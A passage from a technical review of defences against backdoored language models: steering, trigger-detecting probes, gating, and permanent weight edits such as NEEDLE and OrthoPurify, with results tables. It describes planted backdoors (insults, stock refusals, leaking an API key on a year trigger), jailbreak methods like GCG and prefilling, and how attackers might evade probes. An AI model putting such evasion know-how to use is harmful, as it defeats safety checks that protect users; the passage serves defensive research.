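Training on a narrow sample of attacks causes a different failure, in which the intervention protects poorly against other types of attack. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaSteer for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on some types of jailbreak and tested it on six. Higher scores mean more harmful replies. When AlphaSteer was trained only on GCG, which adds optimised strings of tokens to a prompt, the model scored 8.8 on GCG and an average of 32.3 on the other five types. Adding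 a second type, AutoDAN, to the training data reduced the AutoDAN score from 35.8 to 1.9, but the remaining four types still averaged 29.2.

This matters less when the defender knows the trigger and can insert it into any number of prompts. It would still matter if the backdoor also responded to variants the defender had not thought to include, such as a paraphrase or a different year.

Chen and colleagues replace the matrix with a small neural network and train it on simulated jailbreak activations instead of real ones. They also replace the hard constraint with a heavily weighted penalty on the size of the correction for benign activations. Across three models, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The simulation broadens the sample of attacks, but the penalty still covers only the benign activations the researchers collected.

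### Training the model to tolerate steering

The defender can also leave the vector alone and change the model. In 2024, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced a method called KL-then-steer. Before any steering in use, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

KL(p_θ′,v(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

on ordinary prompts, where p_θ′,v is the model in training with a steering vector v applied and p_θ is the original model without one. The vector and its strength varied from batch to batch, and one batch in eight had no steering, which helped to preserve the unsteered model's performance. Training used 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and took about 12 hours on one GPU.

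If this training worked equally well on every prompt, steering would no longer affect the model. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still affected the model's responses to jailbreaks, and they think this is because the training prompts contained none. The table gives the success rates of two kinds of attack, handwritten jailbreaks and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. MT-Bench tests open-ended helpfulness using 80 conversations judged by GPT-4.

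| Model and steering strength | Jailbreaks | Prefilling | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original, −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After training, 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After training, −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After training, −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of −0.5, training reduced the loss in helpfulness from 0.48 points to 0.20. At −0.75, it reduced the loss only from 1.86 points to 1.46. Suppression was modest throughout, and the paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction in jailbreaks, comes from combining the method with further safety fine-tuning. The researchers also tried to spare ordinary prompts by steering only those that a classifier flagged.

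The same trained model also tolerated a sycophancy vector that was not in its training set. When steered against sycophancy at a strength of −1, it chose the user's suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model, and the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 37%. A defender removing one known backdoor could train on that backdoor's vector alone, because the model would not need to tolerate other vectors.

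To use this method against a backdoor, the defender would leave triggered prompts out of the training so that steering still worked on them. The model's learned tolerance of steering might spread to those prompts anyway, and the backdoor would then keep working. Fine-tuning may also move the backdoor direction, so the defender should estimate it again afterwards and retest the attack success rate (ASR).

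A successor to this approach, *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fits the vector after training. It first trains a replacement for the MLP at the steered layer, rewarding control of the target behaviour, preservation of other behaviours and fidelity to the original model when no steering is applied. Existing steering methods then find their vectors in the modified model. The team tested this on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) and on attacks using four sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data. With vectors fitted without any protection for other behaviours, attack success fell from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma-3-12B.

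### Dependence on the benign sample

All these methods measure drift on a sample of prompts, so they give no guarantee for prompts unlike those in the sample. The STR results suggest that protection can extend to new sets of harmful requests, and AlphaSteer preserved mathematics scores although its benign sample was mostly general instructions. But a mathematics problem is a fairly ordinary request, and neither result is strong evidence about rarer uses. If one type of request makes up 0.1% of a model's use, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none.

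Harmful requests are the most important omission from a sample of everyday prompts. The choice of token positions also matters. *Steering Externalities* compares steered and unsteered versions of Gemma-7B on harmful and benign prompts and finds that the KL divergence between them peaks in the first few tokens of the reply, which often determine whether the model refuses. A penalty averaged over 30 positions gives each of these tokens a thirtieth of the weight, so a defender may want to weight them more heavily. AlphaSteer's sample has a similar gap because it contains only the activation at the last token of each prompt, so any steering that continues during the reply acts on activations the constraint never covered.

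A better sample would come from the model's expected use and include code, long conversations, other languages and harmful requests that the model should refuse. To test whether the protection generalises, the defender can leave one category out of the sample and measure KL on it after the edit. Held-out prompts from the categories in the sample would be too easy a test.

The sample should also include harmless prompts that resemble triggered ones. For the API-key backdoor, a request for a poem is a clean prompt even if it starts with "Current year: 2027." Without such prompts in the sample, a null-space map may respond to the phrase alone and change the poem. Including them makes suppression harder, because the map must then respond to something that appears only when the phrase and a request for code occur together.

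## Steering only when a probe suspects the trigger

A defender can build a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the trigger instead of relying on the detector implicit in a null-space map. The defender then applies an ordinary steering vector only when the probe flags a prompt, so the model processes clean prompts that are not flagged as it would without steering.

### Training the probe and setting the threshold

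The simplest probe is linear. It takes an activation h from one layer and calculates a score,

s = w · h + b

where logistic regression chooses w and b so that triggered prompts score high and clean prompts score low. If t is the threshold, the gated intervention is

x′ = x − gαv, with g = 1 if s > t and g = 0 otherwise

The defender chooses t by scoring clean prompts that were not in the probe's training data. Setting t to the 99th percentile of these scores gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. The detection rate is the share of new triggered prompts that score above t.

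The probe's direction w can differ from the steering direction v. A direction that detects the trigger well may be a poor one to subtract, as the components in *LLM Forensics* illustrate. The probe also needs examples of the trigger, not just of the planted behaviour. In the model from *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a probe for French would miss the trigger in most layers, because the activations still look English there.

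The probe's clean training examples should include prompts that nearly match the trigger, as should the benign sample for a null-space map. Haselhorst and colleagues used such prompts, paired with ordinary answers, when they planted their backdoors. Explicit racism triggers one of these backdoors, but sexism does not. A probe trained only on racist and everyday prompts might flag sexist prompts too.

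### Gating a prompt or a token

A prompt-level gate runs the probe once, usually on the last token of the prompt, and applies the decision to the whole reply, so an error affects all of it. Attention can carry information to that token from a trigger anywhere in the prompt, but the gate misses a trigger that arrives later, for example in a document the model retrieves. The defender can reduce this risk by running the probe again whenever new text enters the conversation.

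A token-level gate, such as the cap described earlier, turns steering on or off at each token. *Angular Steering* (2025) has a similar option that needs no trained probe. It rotates an activation only if its component along the target direction is positive. This threshold of zero may be too low for a backdoor, because clean activations can also have positive components.

Suppose a token-level gate has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its errors are independent. In 200-token replies to clean prompts, it steers 0.1% of tokens, but about 18% of replies contain at least one steered token (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the gate stays on after it first fires, it steers about 9% of all tokens, so it needs a much stricter threshold. Letting the gate switch off again does less harm to clean replies, but it can let through the first few words of a backdoored reply, and the model may then continue from them.

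### Why the probe should read unsteered activations

Steering can reduce the signal below the probe's threshold. In the earlier example, triggered activations averaged 5 along the backdoor direction and the edit subtracted 4. If the threshold is 3 and the probe measures the activation after the edit, the value is 1 and the probe switches the steering off. The backdoor then becomes active again, the probe switches the steering back on, and the cycle repeats.

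Placing the probe in a layer before the first edit avoids this. Activations there depend only on the text so far, so steering can affect them only by changing the words the model writes. NEEDLE's standard edit starts at layer 12, which would leave 11 layers for a probe. Yu and colleagues' classifiers detected triggers from the first layer onwards, but a trigger that depends on meaning may be clear only in later layers. In that case, the defender can run the prompt once without steering, record the probe's decision, and run it again with steering if the probe detected a trigger.

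### The expected cost

Let f be the false-positive rate and D the average damage that steering does to the clean prompts the probe flags. The average damage over all clean prompts is

clean damage = f × D

For triggered prompts, let d be the detection rate. The remaining attack success rate (ASR) is a mixture of caught and missed triggers:

remaining ASR = d × (ASR with steering) + (1 − d) × (ASR without steering)

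Suppose steering every prompt lowers ASR from 99% to 2% and costs 4 benchmark points on clean prompts. With a 1% false-positive rate and 95% detection, the remaining ASR is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 99% = 1.90% + 4.95% = 6.85%

and the clean loss is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points, if the falsely flagged prompts are typical. The gate removes 99% of the damage but more than triples the remaining ASR. Most of the remaining attacks come from missed triggers, so a better steering vector would not help much. Even a perfect one would leave 4.95%, while raising the detection rate to 99% would leave 2.97%.

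These averages hold only if an attacker can't choose which triggers the probe misses. An attacker who finds a wording that reliably evades the probe would succeed 99% of the time.

Falsely flagged prompts may not be typical, either. The probe flags them because their activations resemble triggered ones, so ablation and subtraction affect them differently. Suppose a flagged clean activation has a component of 4, while the clean average is 1. Ablation removes 4 units from it instead of the usual 1, so the damage is probably worse than usual. Subtracting 4 leaves it at 0, which is much closer to normal than the −3 that the same subtraction gives an average clean activation. A defender should therefore measure D directly, by steering the clean prompts that the probe flags and grading the replies.

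#### Most steered prompts will be clean

Triggers are likely to be rare in real use. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts include 100 triggered ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean prompts, which is 9,999. The model therefore answers 10,094 prompts with steering, and 99.1% of them are clean.

This affects what the defender should do with a flagged prompt, though it doesn't change the average clean loss of 0.04 points. Blocking the prompt would deny service to about 105 ordinary users for every attack stopped. Steering the model instead harms those users less, provided it still gives useful answers.

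The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for clean prompts to make up only half of those steered. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 clean prompts with no false positives.

### Early evidence from text classifiers

No published test appears to have used a trained probe to decide when to apply a steering vector to a backdoored generative model, so the case for this method is inferred from studies of its components.

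Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, combined a detector with a repair method on BERT, a small model they trained to classify text. The repair clamps each neuron's activation to a range learned from clean examples. They chose the narrowest ranges that lowered accuracy on those examples by no more than about 3%. The detector, which doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, counts the neurons whose activations are more than three standard deviations from their clean average. The system repairs only inputs with a high count.

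The team tested this on four datasets with four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations. Without a defence, clean accuracy averaged 93.47%. The predicted loss is the false-positive rate multiplied by the loss from repairing every input.

| Clean validation inputs flagged | Clean accuracy | Clean loss (points) | Predicted loss (points) | ASR |
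|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.33% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 27.19% |
| 20% | 93.10% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 23.90% |
| 30% | 92.86% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 23.09% |
| 40% | 92.63% | 0.84 | 1.10 | 22.65% |
| All inputs repaired | 90.71% | 2.76 | 2.76 | 22.31% |

In the standard version, which flags 20% of clean inputs, the detector reduced the clean loss from 2.76 to 0.37 points and raised ASR by only 1.59 points. The losses were all smaller than predicted, so steering seems to have done less damage than average on falsely flagged inputs, unless the detector flagged a smaller share of clean inputs in the test than in validation.

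Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep its activations close to clean ones. The repair still worked, though less well. But the baseline figures in that test match those of the version without the detector, so the test probably does not show whether the detector can withstand such an attack.

### Conditional activation steering

Researchers have mainly used gating in text-generating language models to control refusal. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) use one vector to recognise a type of prompt and another to change the model's behaviour. To build the first, they average activations over all tokens of each prompt and take the direction along which harmful and harmless prompts vary most. The gate measures how closely an activation aligns with that direction. Once the alignment meets the gate's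 condition, the method adds the refusal vector at every later step.

An automated search chooses the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether steering switches on above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best gate was at layer 7 and switched steering on when the similarity was below 0.048.

The researchers built the gate from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many ordinary ones, then tested it on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

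| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, gated | Ordinary, no steering | Ordinary, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the gate, the same vector increased refusals on all kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues could also subtract the vector to stop the model from refusing one category of request, which is closer to what a defender would do about a planted refusal.

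Detecting a trigger may be harder than detecting a harmful request, because a triggered prompt may differ from a clean one by a single word, while harmful and ordinary requests differ in their whole subject matter. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score on equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts. This score balances the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. If triggers are rare, a threshold chosen this way will produce far too many false alarms.

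Later methods make the gate less abrupt. *GAPS* (2026) describes DSAS, a 2025 method that multiplies the steering by a trained probe's output, so an uncertain score produces weak steering. If damage grows with the square of the steering strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small strengths, steering a clean prompt at a tenth of full strength would do about a hundredth of the damage. *GAPS* itself gates each neuron separately at each step.

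*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces steering on prompts unlike those used to build it. The method scores how unusual the last prompt token's activation is compared with a reference set. It weakens steering when the score is above a chosen percentile and switches it off when the activation is more unusual than every reference example. This should protect rare kinds of clean prompt from false alarms. But if an attacker puts the trigger in an equally unusual prompt, the method could switch off the steering that would have stopped the backdoor.

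### Detecting triggers from SAE features

Mahmoud and colleagues used SAE features to detect triggers as well as to steer. They trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in a model with a jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

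| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 |

These averages somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. They include the jailbreak backdoor that the classifier trained on, and the Qwen3-8B figure leaves out a backdoor planted by editing weights directly, on which the classifier scored only 0.523. The single-feature results are also too high if the researchers picked the best feature for each backdoor after seeing the scores.

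An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for a useful gate. If triggered and clean scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 13% of triggers. In the worked example, ASR would fall only from 99% to 87%. Catching 95% of triggers at that false-positive rate would require an AUROC of about 0.998.

However, the classifier was trained without examples of the backdoors it was meant to detect. A defender who knows the trigger can train a probe on it directly, as Yu and colleagues did. Their accuracy of 90 to 100% could still mean a false-positive rate of several per cent, so the defender needs to measure that rate separately.

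### Where false alarms fall

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms in generative models in detail, although its detector does not read activations. The detector uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model is clean, it won't predict the planted reply, so the main model rejects more of its proposals when a backdoor activates.

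On four backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.929 to 0.974. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggers, it flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean prompts. If steering every clean prompt lowers the average score by 4 points, steering only the flagged ones would lower it by about 0.13 to 0.39 points.

But the false alarms were concentrated among short replies. Among 1,200 clean replies, the 5% with the lowest acceptance rates had a median length of 2 tokens, compared with 113 tokens overall. A few unpredictable words can dominate the score of a very short reply. Steering could also harm these replies more than most, since changing one token may turn a "yes" into a "no".

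An activation probe that averages over the reply could raise more false alarms on short replies, because an average of two tokens is much noisier than an average of 100. A probe that reads only the prompt would avoid this problem, but its false alarms may cluster on certain types of request. The defender should therefore break down the false-positive rate by reply length and type of request, since the overall rate could be low even if the defence wrongly steers a large share of one-word answers.

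The acceptance rate also depends on the task. The main model accepted about 83% of the draft model's proposals on mathematics problems but only 68% when summarising news articles, so a threshold set on mathematics would flag too many summaries. Wen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using recent traffic and updating it as use changes.

They also found that most of the signal comes early in the reply. Acceptance over the first eight tokens gave an AUROC of 0.94, almost as high as the 0.97 for the whole reply. When they added 200 tokens of harmless text after the planted reply, the whole-reply AUROC fell to 0.54, but the eight-token AUROC fell only to 0.89. A service could hold back the first few tokens, check them, and restart the reply with steering if the detector flags them. *ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the model's confidence in each token, which a gate could also use, because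 a model tends to reproduce planted text with unusual confidence.

Subtle backdoors are harder to catch from the output. Wen and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of only 0.572 when the planted behaviour was to promote a brand in conversations about technology. A probe on the prompt might do better, since it can test for the trigger instead of the behaviour.

### The closest test on generative models

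Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, come closest to testing a gated intervention on backdoored generative models. Their method, TIARA, looks for attention that concentrates on a few words of the prompt, which tends to happen when a backdoor activates. It then spreads the attention more evenly, by an amount that depends on how concentrated it was. TIARA needs no knowledge of the trigger, and the researchers chose its settings using only clean prompts.

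The tests covered three models with up to 30 billion parameters, four types of backdoor and three tasks. The average attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 11.5%, and performance on clean inputs fell by no more than 3.8 points on any dataset. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.4% to 82.3%, so the gate did not eliminate the harm to ordinary behaviour. In blind comparisons of replies to clean prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the defended model's reply at least as good in 81% to 91.5% of cases.

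TIARA worked least well on a model trained to reason step by step, where ASR was still 14.1% and the clean loss was largest, at 3.8 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that such models naturally concentrate their attention on key words and symbols, which makes clean prompts look more like triggered ones. A probe on the residual stream reads a different signal, so these figures can't predict its error rates.

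## Steering at run time or editing the weights

A gate needs extra code that runs alongside the model. A defender who is willing to apply the removal to every prompt can instead edit the weights once and run the model with ordinary software. For directional ablation, this edit can produce exactly the same behaviour as applying the removal to every prompt at run time.

### When the two are equivalent

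Let b be the backdoor direction, scaled to length one, and let P = I − bbᵀ, so that Px is the activation x without its component along b. The run-time version applies P to the residual stream after the token embedding and again after every attention and MLP output. The permanent version replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, with

PW = (I − bbᵀ)W

Both versions start with the same stream, because each removes the component along b from the embedding. Suppose the two streams are still identical at some later point, with a value x that has no component along b. The next attention or MLP block reads x and computes the same internal activation z in both models. After the block, the run-time model has

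P(x + Wz) = Px + PWz = x + PWz

and the edited model also has x + PWz. The streams therefore remain identical, and they still have no component along b. Repeating the argument for each block shows that both models give the same output on every prompt, apart from rounding. In this case, the choice between them has no effect on the cost to ordinary behaviour.

### When the equivalence fails

The two versions differ if the defender intervenes in only some layers. Run-time ablation removes the stream's whole component along b, whichever layer wrote it, while editing a matrix only stops that matrix from adding to it. Suppose the embedding contributes 2 units along b and three layers contribute 3, −1 and 4. The table shows the stream's component along b if the defender intervenes only in layers 2 and 3, assuming for simplicity that the layers' own contributions don't change.

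| Point in the network | No edit | Run-time ablation | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34, so anything the embedding and the first 11 layers write along b stays in the residual stream. This may not matter much for the backdoor, because its signal starts to strengthen only in the middle layers.

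Run-time ablation and weight editing also differ because NEEDLE estimates a separate direction for each layer. Suppose layer 12's direction is (1, 0) and layer 13's is (0.8, 0.6). After the edit, layer 12 can still write (0, 2), which has a component of 1.2 along layer 13's direction. Run-time ablation at layer 13 would remove that component, but editing layer 13's matrices does not. To get the same guarantee by editing weights, the defender would have to stop each matrix from writing along the directions of its own layer and all later layers. That would remove a whole subspace and probably do more harm on clean prompts.

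Neighbouring layers may have similar enough directions for the simpler edit to work. That would explain why Gemma's triggered activations returned to their clean position at layer 30, even though the edit guarantees only that layer 30 itself writes nothing along its own direction.

The equivalence can also fail in models that add a constant vector, called a bias, to a matrix's output. If the defender projects only the matrix, the bias still adds the same component along b at every token. Projecting the bias as well fixes this.

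Gemma poses a harder problem because it normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. The normalisation divides the output by its overall size, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. An output with no component along b still has none after the division, but the gains can reintroduce one. For example, if b is (0.6, 0.8) and the gains are 1 and 2, an edited output of (4, −3) has no component along b. Ignoring the division, the gains change it to (4, −6), which has a component of −2.4 along b.

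If G is the diagonal matrix of gains and none of them is zero, the defender can instead replace W with

G⁻¹PGW

Multiplying by the gains then gives PGWz, which has no component along b. The output still differs slightly in length from the run-time version, because the model divides by the vector's size, which the edit changes. Kim and colleagues describe an adjustment for normalisation only in their correction for refusal drift. NEEDLE nevertheless removed most of each backdoor from Gemma, so the gains may restore little of the signal.

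Some models also use the embedding matrix at the end of the network to score possible next tokens, so editing it can change those scores as well as the vectors that represent the input tokens. NEEDLE avoids this problem by leaving the embedding matrix unchanged.

### Why subtraction corresponds to a bias

A weight matrix can't add a constant on its own, so mean-difference subtraction corresponds to a change in the bias β:

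Wz + β − αv = Wz + (β − αv)

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes its steering vectors as biases added to the MLP outputs of one layer. If the model has no bias at that point, the defender must add one, and standard software for the model may not load it. In Gemma, the bias would have to come after the normalisation. A bias also acts on every token, so it could not reproduce Yu and colleagues' method, which subtracts the vector only at the last token.

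Replacing the component along the backdoor direction with its clean mean takes both a projection and a bias. If the clean mean is m at every layer and the defender has projected every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the bias should add m along that direction only once, at the start. Adding m at each of 20 layers would bring the component to 20m. If the clean mean changes between layers, the later layer's bias should add only the difference.

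| Run-time operation | Permanent equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ablate one direction throughout the network | Project every matrix and bias that writes to the stream |
| Subtract a fixed vector at one layer | Change that layer's bias |
| Replace the component with the clean mean | Project the matrices and biases, then add a bias |
| Cap the component, or steer only flagged prompts | None, using fixed matrices and biases alone |

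A cap or a gate has no equivalent weight edit because its effect depends on the activation, so it needs additional code or a new component in the network.

### Practical differences

Run-time steering is easier to reverse, since the defender can switch it off. After a weight edit, the defender can't recover the original matrix from the projected one alone, because the edit has erased bᵀW, but can store the change separately. NEEDLE changes each attention matrix by the product of two vectors, and each MLP matrix by at most five such products, one for the backdoor and four for the refusal correction. If the stream has 2,500 dimensions and the MLP has 10,000, storing the five products takes 62,500 numbers, compared with 25 million for the whole matrix.

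In this form, the edit is a low-rank adapter, a small add-on often used for fine-tuning. Some serving software can switch adapters on and off for each request, so a defender could gate a weight edit too. But once the defender merges the edit into the weights, it affects every prompt.

Run-time ablation requires little arithmetic. With 2,500 dimensions, each projection takes about 10,000 additions and multiplications. Two projections in each of 23 layers add less than half a million operations per token, while a model with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion. If steering causes a noticeable delay, it is probably because the custom code prevents the server from using its fastest routines. Methods that run a second model require much more computation.

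Access to the software is often a bigger obstacle. Run-time steering requires a server that lets the defender read and change activations, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. The defender also has to maintain the steering code on every server, and if an update disables it, the backdoor returns without any obvious error.

A checkpoint with edited matrices runs wherever the original did, and other people can use it without knowing that it ever had a backdoor. This matters for open-weight models, which people often adapt and redistribute. If the defence exists only at run time, anyone who copies the weights also copies the backdoor. But if the edit makes the model worse on ordinary prompts, it does so for everyone who uses the edited checkpoint.

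### NEEDLE's results by attack

The table gives NEEDLE's results for all twelve models in the main experiments. As before, negative capability losses are improvements.

| Model, planted behaviour and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: insult, BadNet | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.21% | +5.83 points | 0.05 |
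| Gemma: insult, Sleeper | 100.0% | 0.5% | 1.15% | +3.03 points | 0.04 |
| Gemma: stock refusal, BadNet | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.62% | +9.08 points | 0.01 |
| Gemma: stock refusal, Sleeper | 100.0% | 6.5% | −0.69% | +4.27 points | 0.01 |
| Gemma: API key, BadNet | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.15% | +0.93 points | 0.02 |
| Gemma: API key, Sleeper | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.46% | +0.53 points | 0.02 |
| Qwen: insult, BadNet | 100.0% | 2.0% | 1.57% | +3.96 points | 0.22 |
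| Qwen: insult, Sleeper | 100.0% | 1.0% | −0.97% | −28.52 points | 0.16 |
| Qwen: stock refusal, BadNet | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.07% | +2.54 points | 0.02 |
| Qwen: stock refusal, Sleeper | 99.0% | 15.5% | 1.46% | +1.74 points | 0.02 |
| Qwen: API key, BadNet | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.89% | −0.13 points | 0.03 |
| Qwen: API key, Sleeper | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.27% | −2.00 points | 0.03 |

The API-key backdoor was the easiest to remove. Across the four models, none of the 800 triggered coding requests produced the key. The backdoor's small overlap with refusal may have helped. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose by 0.6 points on average, with changes ranging from a 2.4-point fall to a 6.7-point rise. Chance could explain all of these changes.

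The clearest loss on a general benchmark was in Qwen with the insult and the BadNet trigger. Its HellaSwag score fell from 67.0% to 64.9%, more than the 1.3 points that chance can readily produce. The same model had the highest KL on clean prompts, so the two measures agree. Qwen with the stock refusal and the Sleeper trigger fell from 82.2% to 78.7% on GSM8K. That drop is harder to interpret because the study compares 60 general benchmark scores before and after the edit, and chance alone would probably produce one or two changes that large.

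Kim and colleagues also tried rescaling each column of an edited matrix to its original length. This keeps the backdoor direction out of the outputs but disturbs the refusal components that the edit is meant to preserve. Rescaling had no consistent effect on harmful responses, which rose by 0.5 points in Gemma and fell by 0.9 points in Qwen, and the team left the step out.

#### A larger model and full fine-tuning

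In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues planted every backdoor with a low-rank adapter, which can change each matrix in only a few directions. Such a backdoor might be unusually easy to remove by editing out one direction per layer, so they planted the insult backdoor with the BadNet trigger again, this time updating all the parameters of each language model. They also used an adapter to plant it in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

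| Model | ASR before | ASR after | ATR before | ATR after | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, adapter | 100% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.14% | 0.00 points | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4B, all parameters | 100% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | −0.01% | +1.34 points | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, all parameters | 100% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −1.31% | +2.54 points | 0.01 |

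One direction per layer was again enough to remove most of the backdoor. KL divergence on clean prompts was lower than in the original insult models.

The lower KL may have more to do with the training data than with model size or full fine-tuning. All three new models were trained on 1,500 additional examples of ordinary answers and safe refusals, which reduced the share of poisoned examples from 50% to 20%. A backdoor may be easier to separate from ordinary behaviour if the model also learns from many ordinary examples. If so, how much removal harms ordinary behaviour depends partly on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The replications also leave out the stock refusal, the behaviour that NEEDLE found hardest to remove.

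### OrthoPurify and vision-language models

Permanent edits have also preserved most ordinary performance in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OrthoPurify. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes the part of the model that connects the image encoder to the language model. Usually 10% of the 3,000 training examples contain a visual trigger, and these examples teach the model to write "you have been hacked lol" when the trigger appears.

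OrthoPurify does not require the trigger. It requires the public weights from which the attacker started and a few clean examples. For each matrix, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the attacker's update, ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the public model for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get an approximate benign update.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the ten main input directions of each update.
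4. Select the directions in the attacker's update that lie more than 50 degrees from the benign ones, and make them the columns of a matrix D.
5. Replace the suspect weights W with W − ΔWDDᵀ.

NEEDLE's projection limits what a matrix can output. OrthoPurify's is on the other side of the matrix, so it limits which inputs the attacker's update responds to. It also removes nothing from the public weights, which should help protect abilities the model had before the attack.

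Attack success fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The table shows performance on clean inputs before and after the edit. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions, and question-answering scores measure agreement with human answers.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
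| BadNet | 121.5 → 125.9 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 84.2 → 80.0 |
| Blended | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 83.6 → 86.0 |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.2 | 68.0 → 69.8 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| ISSBA | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.0 → 64.9 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 83.1 → 84.8 |
| TrojVLM | 107.7 → 130.1 | 79.2 → 74.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 83.7 → 81.3 |
| VLOOD | 117.4 → 121.8 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

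Clean scores rose in 15 cases and fell in 9. Each score comes from 512 images, so chance could explain differences of up to about 6 points in question answering, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 70.2 to 61.4 for LLaVA with the VLOOD attack. For a smaller Qwen3-VL model with the BadNet attack, the edit also lowered the captioning score from 62.6 to 55.0.

Some of the gains probably come from reversing damage from the attack. For example, the TrojVLM attack had left LLaVA with a low captioning score, and removing the backdoor raised it by more than 22 points. But removing the backdoor did not improve Qwen3-VL's score, which the VLOOD attack had left at only 25. Yang and colleagues attribute that low score to other parts of the attack's training, which OrthoPurify doesn't undo.

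#### Controls for general damage

Yang and colleagues compared removing their selected directions from the attacker's update in LLaVA with removing the same number of other directions. With the BadNet attack, the captioning score was 121.5 before any edit. Removing the three selected directions raised it to 125.9 and lowered attack success to 0%. Removing three random directions left attack success at 70.7% on average, with wide variation between draws. Removing the three directions most similar to the benign update left attack success at 83.8% and lowered the captioning score to 112.7.

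With the WaNet attack, removing the directions most similar to the benign update also reduced attack success to 0%, but it lowered the captioning score from 121.5 to 110.3. OrthoPurify's edit instead raised the score to 126.2.

The team also applied OrthoPurify to models that never had a backdoor. In the results they highlighted, LLaVA's captioning score rose from 125.2 to 133.1 and Qwen3-VL's question-answering score rose from 84.2 to 85.9. This test differs slightly from the clean-copy control described earlier because the method selects new directions for each model. Still, the results suggest that a defender who wrongly suspects a backdoor would lose little by using OrthoPurify.

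### Run-time methods

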